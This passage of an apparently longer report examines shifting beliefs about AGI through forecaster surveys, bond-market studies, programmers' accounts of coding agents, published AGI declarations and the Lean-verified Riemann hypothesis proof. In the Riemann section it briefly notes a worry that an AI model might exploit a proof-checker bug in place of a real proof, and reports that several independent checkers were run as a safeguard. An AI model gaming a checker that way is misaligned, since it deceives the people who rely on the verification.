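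| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50% chance by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
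| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the dates refer to different milestones, so someone could accept both without contradiction. AI research is one occupation, and a computer can check much of the work, whereas LEAP's definition covers every office job in the economy, limits the cost and requires a majority of experts to agree.

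The two groups still disagree when the milestones are similar. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. LEAP's experts gave only about a 20% chance that AI would meet a somewhat easier standard by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it never does so this century. The AI Futures Project forecasters answered six months later, with more evidence, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. They are also a handful of people known for expecting fast progress, while LEAP recruited experts from several fields.

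### The same people, asked again

LEAP's organisers plan to survey the same people repeatedly for three years, which avoids the risk that a later sample simply contains more optimists. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, they asked panelists how much AI would affect society by 2040, using the "Technological Richter Scale", which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

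Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely rose, from 7.18 to 7.25. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Those decreases would be hard to explain if the experts had witnessed an obvious leap in those nine months.

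The same data can look much more dramatic when reported as the level each person thought most likely, which the Forecasting Research Institute also published. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". These figures exaggerate the change, because someone who had given level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 34% chance could switch by moving two points to level 8. A reporter could truthfully write that most experts now rank AI with electricity, but this would suggest a change of mind that few of them had.

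Most experts were also very uncertain to begin with. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If an expert thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in either 2035 or 2070, new evidence can move the middle of that range by several years without astonishing them.

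LEAP's spring survey also shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. The panel predicted the longest time horizon on software tasks, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three groups had expected the time horizon to roughly double by December, but it did so in under three weeks.

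The AI Futures Project also publishes repeated forecasts by the same people, though only a few people take part. Early in 2026 they were predicting when AI would reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's next update, published later that year, reported that its dates "haven't changed much" and had become only slightly earlier, although the group had since improved its model and felt more confident.

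Before the November update, the author with the earliest forecast gave even odds that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterward, every author thought 2027 likely. This fully counts as a perceived shift, because the same people moved their forecasts by a year or more within months. Their main reason was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that estimate is right, something important had changed there. But they all relied on it and could all be wrong together, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

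### What bond prices can show

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong, and their beliefs about the far future affect the price of long-term government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, therefore studied US bond yields around the dates when AI companies released major models. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer locks in at today's price, so it falls when the price rises.

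The link to AI comes from a standard result in finance. Take a bond that pays one unit of consumption, such as a basket of goods, in h years. Its yield y depends on how much investors expect to value that payment:

y = E[M]^(−1/h) − 1

M measures how much an extra unit of consumption in h years is worth to people compared with one today, and E[M] is its expected value. People who think AI will make them much richer have less need of an extra unit later, so they save less, E[M] falls and yields rise. People who think AI may kill everyone also have little reason to save, which raises yields. Greater uncertainty about future income lowers yields, because people save more as a precaution.

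Andrews and Farboodi used 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They measured how yields moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. Many of these periods overlapped because 16 of the dates were in 2025, so they used a regression that estimates a separate average effect for each day before and after a release and adds the effects together where periods overlap.

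Bond yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The decline began before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders get early access to new models. To test whether it could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant in the shorter window of 15 trading days on either side (p = 0.039), but not in the longer window (p = 0.132). A second method, which shifted the bond data in time and kept the release dates fixed, gave weaker results for both windows. The pattern is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

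They then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to split the releases into two groups. Its users estimate when a single AI system will pass a hard version of the Turing test, handle general robotic tasks and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, but they did not rise around the second, perhaps because even those releases made forecasters on average more confident of human-level AI by 2040.

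The forecast date for AGI moved later around almost half of the major model releases. Even without the bond data, this suggests that forecasters did not see every major model as a leap toward AGI. They had already expected progress, so a model that was better than the last could still disappoint them.

It is much less certain what investors came to believe. In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely, either human extinction or such abundance that savings stop mattering. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 points. If all 30 effects had lasted, the first figure would add up to roughly 1.5 points of annual growth, most of what a rich country normally has. It is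 hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic while investing heavily in AI companies.

Other economists have suggested reasons why yields could fall even if people expect AI to raise growth. The gains may go mostly to people who own shares, leaving those who buy safe bonds expecting to be poorer. Wealthy owners may save most of their gains, which would increase demand for safe assets. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, an explanation that Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Howard Kung and colleagues. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields are bad news for AI optimists.

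*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the analysis to open models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields rose after open releases and fell after closed ones, so the total effect of AI releases may be smaller than the original study implied. The result also makes it harder to use yields as a simple measure of how impressive a model was, since there is no obvious reason an advance should move them in opposite directions depending on the licence.

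Andrews and Farboodi have become more cautious. In the first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), they wrote that under a simple model the declines meant lower growth expectations, a lower perceived risk of extinction, or both. In 2026 they concluded that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data cannot show which belief changed. Their data show many small movements over three years, and no single release seems to have transformed investors' expectations. The study ends in December 2025, so it does not cover investors' reactions to the models of 2026.

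### Do insiders see further?

Anthropic's employees may expect more from AI because they have seen more of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that staff were using interactively. Agents wrote so much that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read it all. The company also produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Better hiring cannot fully explain these gains, because individual employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools.

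Few other Americans have worked like this. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. In that case, its staff would be describing in 2026 what other office workers will say in a few years. But Anthropic is unusual because its staff are good at using AI and their work suits it. A hospital or a building company might never work this way.

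Insiders can also point to the record of outside forecasters, who were badly surprised by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for thousands of predictions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In LEAP's first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November 2026.

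These cases show that outsiders have underestimated AI in mathematics, where progress has been especially fast, but not that insiders are right about the whole economy. Murphy and colleagues found that most LEAP forecasts were far more conservative than laboratory leaders' statements that superintelligence was imminent. If AI progresses more slowly in ordinary jobs than in mathematics, outsiders' forecasts of AGI could still be more accurate than insiders', even if the outsiders were wrong about the Olympiad.

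The sceptical explanation for the gap is selection. People who thought AI would soon stall had little reason to join Anthropic, so a poll of its staff leaves out most of the doubters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company of "true believers", effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls". Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and many of them were worried about powerful AI years before there were any capable chatbots, so any who brought that view to Anthropic did not learn it from working there.

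The hopeful employees have a more obvious reason for their belief, since those who own shares have a lot to gain if AI becomes as powerful as they expect. Anthropic began its sales pitch to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page, less than four weeks after it published the survey. Nolan puts the value of the newly public company at $1 trillion. Deliberate exaggeration seems unlikely, because an internal poll in August was a poor way to raise the share price, but people can sincerely come to believe what would make them rich.

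In Anthropic's survey, staff mostly did not rate AI's current abilities well above the public's rating. Unless they were thinking only of released models, this is some evidence against the simplest insider argument, that their main advantage is secret knowledge of much stronger models. A better version is that staff have seen how fast the systems improve. Someone who has watched three generations of models take over parts of their own job has a better sense of the speed than someone who sees only the latest one. Selection could produce exactly the same pattern, because a believer and a doubter can easily agree about what a system does today, which they can test, and still disagree about 2030.

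Superforecasters are a useful comparison because the institute chose them for accuracy, and most do not work at AI companies. They gave slightly earlier dates than the experts in LEAP, and their estimates of AI's impact rose about twice as much as the experts' over nine months. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the median expert said 2030. So people outside the industry can become more convinced from public evidence that AI will move quickly. The superforecasters still put AGI two decades later than many laboratory staff would.

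The gap also appears outside a single company and on questions other than dates. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the difference between AI experts' optimism and the public's worries was "night and day". In LEAP's spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Since the superforecasters were the most hopeful, a financial stake in AI cannot be the only reason for optimism.

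A second poll of Anthropic's staff would help show whether they formed their expectations through experience at work or were selected for already holding them, especially if it compared new employees with long-serving ones. The same employees should become more confident the longer they stay if experience changes their minds, whereas new employees should arrive with nearly the same expectations as everyone else if selection is the main cause. Sacher and colleagues compared the two groups' expectations of AI in both 2027 and 2030, so by the end of next year it should be possible to see whose 2027 expectations were closer.

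## Personal reports that AI has crossed a line

The most vivid claims of a sudden shift come from people describing their own work with AI. These reports are anecdotal, each covering one person's or team's experience rather than a representative sample. The best documented come from programmers who found that coding agents became dependable around November and December 2025. They are good evidence that these programmers began to work differently. Over the next three months, several writers went further and declared that AGI had arrived, which is much harder to support.

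### Coding agents in late 2025

Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, did not rely on it at first because he had to correct it too often. His opinion changed after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls it as the first model with which Claude Code usually did the right thing without correction. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, had a similar effect on its agent, Codex.

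Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, calls both models incremental improvements, but adds that an improvement sometimes takes a model across "an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". Coding agents had often made mistakes, but now they were reliable enough for him to use every day. On this account, his use of the agents changed much more abruptly than their abilities did.

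Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, described a sharper break. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was at least a decade away and that the industry was pretending its models were amazing when "it's slop" (Fortune, 2025). He also said AI agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left the rest to agents, but by December the proportions had reversed. He called this the biggest change to how he programmed in roughly two decades. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

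Karpathy's report is credible because he had publicly taken the opposite view only weeks before. But his reversal was about coding agents, and someone can believe that coding agents now work and still think AGI is ten years away.

Willison (2026) collected similar reports on his blog. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, tried to make the new models fail by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept completing them correctly. He judged Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models from a few months earlier, and complained that nobody could say so in public without sounding like a promoter. He did not say what had increased tenfold, so the phrase expresses his impression rather than a measurement.

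The public graph of code contributions by Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, is a record that does not depend on memory. It shows scattered activity from June to November 2025 and a marked rise from December to February. The rise shows he was producing more code, but an agent can easily inflate such a count. In March 2026, one of his projects made 93 changes to a piece of Shopify's software after an agent ran about 120 experiments. The software ended up 53% faster on its benchmarks, which is a better sign of quality than the number of changes. The agent had ideal conditions for this work, since it could use 974 existing tests to check at once whether a change had broken something.

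Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software development, also dates the change to November. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as the important models, whereas Willison names GPT-5.1. Fowler quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last line of code by hand "sometime in late 2025", after almost four decades. Tornhill did not realise it at the time and worked out the date later, when other people were already talking about a turning point. Fowler also quotes Willison's remark about the invisible line, so their accounts are not fully independent.

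### Did the agents improve, or did people start paying attention?

Willison and Fowler both mention the Christmas break, when people who had been too busy to experiment had time to try the new models. Perhaps the agents had been nearly as good in September and few people had noticed. In a May 2026 thread titled *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a commenter wondered how much the inflection point was "a thing vs marketing", because the latest models still struggled when asked to make a game.

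The holidays could explain why so many programmers changed their habits in the same few weeks, but they do not explain Willison's or Karpathy's experience, because both had tried agents earlier and found them unreliable. Willison had known Claude Code for nine months when Opus 4.5 came out. But if a programmer first tried an agent on 27 December, that date is not evidence of when agents became good.

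The complaint about games is also broadly consistent with what Willison reported. In August 2026 he had a newer model, Claude Fable 5, build a game, which he found "played really poorly". By his account, models that were dependable at ordinary programming were still bad at making games nine months later. Programmers with different projects could reasonably disagree about whether anything important had happened.

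None of these people timed their work before and after the change, and trials have found that programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Karpathy's figures are less open to this objection because he estimated how much code he wrote by hand, which is easier to notice than hours saved.

### Three turning points in a year

On 24 November 2026, the first anniversary of Opus 4.5's release, Willison counted three turning points in twelve months. The first was dependable coding agents, which he dates to November 2025.

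The second came in June and July 2026 with what Willison calls "Fable class" models, which can solve a problem by brute force when given a goal and the necessary tools. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, but US export controls made it unavailable after three days, and he did not regain access until 1 July. When he asked it to fix a display fault in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server to find the cause. Months later, to find something that kept beeping in a room full of boxes, he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones. They located the source to within about 40 centimetres. He also counts GPT-6 Astra in this class.

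He dates the third to September and October 2026, when models became very good at 3D modelling and making games. That September he had reassured an audience that it still seemed only humans could design a fun game. Then he told Opus 5.5 to make his dull strategy game "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

Willison's reaction was the reverse of the AI effect. He had said publicly what he thought machines could not do, and when a model did it, he admitted he had been wrong and did not play down the achievement. But he was the only judge of a game he had helped to make. It was also a different game from the one that had disappointed him in August, so the models were not tested on the same task.

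Willison has not decided whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth turning point or another incremental improvement, although he is getting a great deal done with it. If turning points come every few months, they are no longer rare, and they could be how fairly steady progress looks to one user as one task after another becomes worth handing over. He does not call any of the three earlier turning points the arrival of AGI.

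### Declarations that AGI had arrived

Other writers did make that claim, including the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan on 4 January 2026. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, argues that the important word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general". He points out that landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, each did one thing, while language models turned out to do an open-ended range of things. He dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could handle many language tasks without special training for each. Sloan says GPT-3 did better than models built for those tasks, but it did so on only some of them.

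Sloan thinks AI crossed the line more than five years before he declared that it had, "like crossing into another state without noticing the sign". He claims that AI passed a threshold but does not report perceiving a shift.

To support this, Sloan imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to the GPT-3 researchers in 2020, and he has no doubt they would call it AGI. They might, but they would be judging before they had found the models' weaknesses. A computer scientist from 1960 who saw Deep Blue play chess might have been just as sure. The bigger gap in the argument is that it requires breadth but sets no minimum level of skill. Sloan accepts that the models have no access to the physical world and still can't handle many tasks with symbols, and he considers this compatible with AGI.

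Sloan also has a strategic reason for declaring that AGI has arrived. If AGI is always just ahead, companies can keep asking for more money and electricity to reach it. Conceding that they have succeeded forces them to answer the question "what now?" Sloan openly distinguishes this reason for saying AGI has arrived from evidence that it has.

He doubts that company insiders understand their products best. When he worked at Twitter, almost all the staff used the service heavily, yet the company repeatedly failed to make it understandable to newcomers. People who spend all day with a system may know one way of using it extremely well. This weakens the case for trusting AI lab staff's expectations over everyone else's.

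*2026: This is AGI*, an essay by investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI more practically, as "the ability to figure things out". According to the essay, this requires knowledge, which came from the training behind ChatGPT; reasoning, which came with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024; and the ability to keep trying until something works, which came with the latest coding agents.

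Its main example is a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, switches to conference talks, checks which speakers have an active following, and looks for signs that someone might be ready to move. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email. The essay names neither the founder nor the candidate, and the story stops before anyone replies, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent found the right person or only made a plausible case for one.

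The essay compares agents with people who can work alone for hours, but it also weakens that claim by estimating that agents can probably work reliably for only about 30 minutes. Its date of 2028 for a full working day depends on a forecast that this time will double every seven months, and so grow sixteenfold in 28 months. The investors admit that agents "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path" and say they have no authority to define AGI technically. They also have an obvious interest in founders believing that now is the time to start a company.

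In February, *AGI is Here* (2026) appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 about two weeks earlier. The author tried to recall what he would have expected of AGI in 2018, and listed four abilities:

- thinking, including new kinds of reasoning
- planning actions that nobody has planned before
- achieving goals, including intermediate goals that the system sets for itself
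- enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can do

He thought it hard to deny that the new models had the first three. On the fourth, he conceded that they could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributed this to the software and equipment around them. He called the result "minimum viable AGI", and said he could delegate more programming to them than he would expect of a junior engineer.

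The criteria are easy to meet because a system can meaningfully attempt a task and still fail. The author also wrote them in 2026, after he had seen the models, so they lack the authority of a standard set in advance. He was unsure about the date, and thought the announcement should perhaps have come with earlier models such as GPT-5, but that people would have found it easier to dismiss then.

One commenter said that the author used the models mainly for coding, which they did best, and that they were much less competent at other work. Another listed four thresholds they considered more important, including replacing a junior office worker and surviving on the internet by earning money to pay for computing power. This commenter thought models were not close to any of the four, because they could not keep learning and could work without help only on tasks that would take a person up to about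 12 hours. When a third asked for examples, the author replied that he had written the post mostly because he was "freaking out", and that readers should treat it as the judgement of someone who had followed the subject for 25 years.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd answers the sandwich argument by pointing out that building the right software around a model is a large part of the challenge, so if nobody has built it yet, AGI does not yet exist. He also thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. He accepts that calling Opus 4.6 AGI would show how much more general it is than older AI, but most people use "AGI" for a system more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and Opus 4.6 did not meet that standard.

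Duraisamy (2026) also publicly changed his mind, in *Artificial jagged/operational General Intelligence is here*. He had long argued that AGI was a distraction from making models useful, but in February 2026 he wrote, "I admit I was wrong." He still judged most of the agents of 2025 unimpressive. He expected a dramatic change from running something like a hundred copies of Opus 4.6 together, so his declaration was partly a forecast too.

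### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case comes from four academics in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Their case does not rely on anyone's experience of using a model.

Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, explains the reasoning behind a comment written there. On this view, general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. It does not require freedom from error or skill at everything, because everyone agrees that individual humans have general intelligence, and no human meets either standard. It also does not require a humanlike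 brain or superhuman ability.

Chen and colleagues then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that anyone who accepts that ordinary people have general intelligence should accept that the models do too.

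They answer objections by finding human parallels. They compare models' false statements to people's false memories. In reply to the objection that models have no body, they point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, yet nobody thought him less intelligent. Each parallel is reasonable by itself, but together they are less convincing because they involve different people. Hawking could barely move, but he could learn for decades and remember what he had learned. Matching each of a model's weaknesses to some human doesn't show that the model is as generally intelligent as a human, because there may be no human who has all of those weaknesses at once.

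Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that consistently intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept every test result without accepting the claim.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people altogether. Scientists do not fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so they have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism already explains what the models do, and that only behaviour it cannot fully explain would be evidence of AGI.

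That standard seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of nerve cells, people would still be intelligent. Someone can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a new problem. Bergen, one of the four academics who wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers in the field do not understand why their methods succeeded.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that Chen and colleagues have quietly weakened the meaning of AGI, which originally required flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. Benchmarks are poor evidence of such competence because developers can train models on the tests or on very similar material. A model can also reach the right answer by the wrong process. Psychologists once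 trained pigeons to pick out photographs of people, and the pigeons could do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. Chen and colleagues could reply that intelligence need not work as it does in humans, but this does not fully answer the point, because unjustified confidence is also a practical failing.

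Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. They also discount AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, partly on the grounds that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. That does not account for AI's solutions to the others.

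At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later, Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors of the kind Huang's company makes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agreed that the post sounded like marketing, but accused Marcus of moving to a list of ten requirements, several of which looked more like superintelligence than AGI.

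### What the witnesses count as signs

The reports rely on four main signs, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Sign | Who relies on it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over whole tasks | Karpathy, Tornhill, *AGI is Here* | Code is unusually easy to test, so handing it over is safer than in most jobs |
| AI works for hours without supervision | Sequoia Capital, Willison | A system can run for a long time and achieve little |
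| AI can attempt many kinds of task | Sloan, Chen and colleagues | Breadth does not guarantee skill |
| AI surprises an expert | Woolf, Duraisamy | Surprise also depends on what the expert expected |

Handing over whole tasks is the most informative of these, because misjudging the model has consequences that merely praising it does not. A programmer who delegates 80% of the work to a bad agent will soon have broken software and will probably go back to writing code by hand.

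A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, not by how long an AI works unsupervised. Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours on Willison's game, but a skilled person might have needed much more or much less time.

In early 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote "Shock! Shock!" after learning that Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He added that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". Knuth was an excellent judge of that one result because he knew how hard the problem was and could check the answer. But his surprise shows only that the model did better than he had expected, and someone with higher expectations might have found the same solution unremarkable.

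### Earlier excitement, and a disappointment

People have felt such surprise before. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away. The win astonished people who knew Go, but AlphaGo could only play Go.

ChatGPT impressed far more people because anyone could talk to it about anything. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that "a threshold was reached, as if a space alien suddenly appeared" (quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*). But developers had already been using closely related models for months, so much of the change in November 2022 was that the general public could easily use a chatbot of this kind for the first time.

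A few months later, in March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tried an early version of GPT-4 on many kinds of tasks and suggested that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. The paper is closer to expert testimony than to a controlled experiment, since outside researchers did not have that version and could not repeat the tests. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI.

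The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many users, although Altman had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate. Some missed the older models, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT. A fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer also made it seem less capable on the first day. OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o, an older favourite, for paying users.

Three months later OpenAI released GPT-5.1, one of the two models behind Willison's first turning point. The version number suggests that OpenAI considered it a minor update. In August the public had been expecting something close to AGI and was using the model mainly for chat, whereas the programmers in November wanted an agent that made fewer mistakes. The model that disappointed the public in August may therefore have been quite similar to the one that impressed programmers in November.

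### How common the experience was, and what caused it

Enthusiastic posts cannot show how many people had the same experience, because those who noticed no change had little reason to write about it. *AGI is Here* took the early reaction as a sign that readers mostly agreed. One reader replied that he disagreed completely but had not said so because he didn't want a debate, and that many others had probably stayed silent too.

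The causes are also hard to separate. Willison's comparison of Claude Code before and after Opus 4.5 comes closest to a test, because he already knew the tool. But Anthropic may have improved the tool over those nine months, and he had probably become better at using agents. Separating these effects would require running the old and new models on the same tasks with the same version of the tool, and none of the witnesses describes doing so.

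The dates people give are better evidence of whether AI crossed a single line. If it had, people in different fields should have noticed at about the same time. Programmers dated the change to the end of 2025, while a commenter in the Hacker News thread said the big change for security researchers came in spring 2026. Willison gives autumn 2026 for games. Someone else in the thread asked what the past six months had been like for people who do not program.

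## Reactions to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Programmers who reported a turning point chose their own signs of it, often after a model had impressed them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because some people had said years earlier that an AI able to prove it would be alarming. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof came years before most forecasters expected. People who accept it still disagree about whether it is relevant to AGI.

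### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The Riemann hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number x above 1 independently had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, the expected number of primes up to n would be the sum of these probabilities. The hypothesis is that the true count never differs from this sum by much more than the square root of n. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the expected count should not be off by much more than a million, the square root of a trillion.

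Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have since proved hundreds of results that hold if it is true, so the new proof confirms all of them. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but the check can still go wrong if the code proves a slightly different statement or the checking program has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, describes how volunteers dealt with both problems. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts had vetted, and two separate programs confirmed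 that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks that Sutherland ran on all 175,187 files. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why people wanted more than one program to check the proof. During 2026 AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

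The proof's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. Luke Sernau and collaborators soon rewrote the code, reducing it from 17 million lines to about 76,000.

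### How they divided the work

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's own account, which is the main account of who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He chose the real setting that most resembled it, and from there, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

He gives one example. Mathematicians long ago proved an easier relative of the hypothesis with an argument that depends on counting certain points several times. Nothing obvious plays that role for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude proposed that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this line alone to make other mathematicians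 "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied much of what made it work. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he has a reason to praise it, but mathematicians also have a strong reason to keep credit for themselves.

Nobody has shown whether Claude could have proved the hypothesis without Alpöge. The closest thing to a test is an attempt that Anthropic reported in August. Claude was unable to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, although the attempt led to a new result about the distribution of primes. That failure doesn't prove that Alpöge made the difference, because the conditions were not the same. Alpöge's timeline of the successful work, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, starts with a related result from OpenAI that Claude did not have in August. Anthropic may also have improved the model since then.

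### Forecasts before and after

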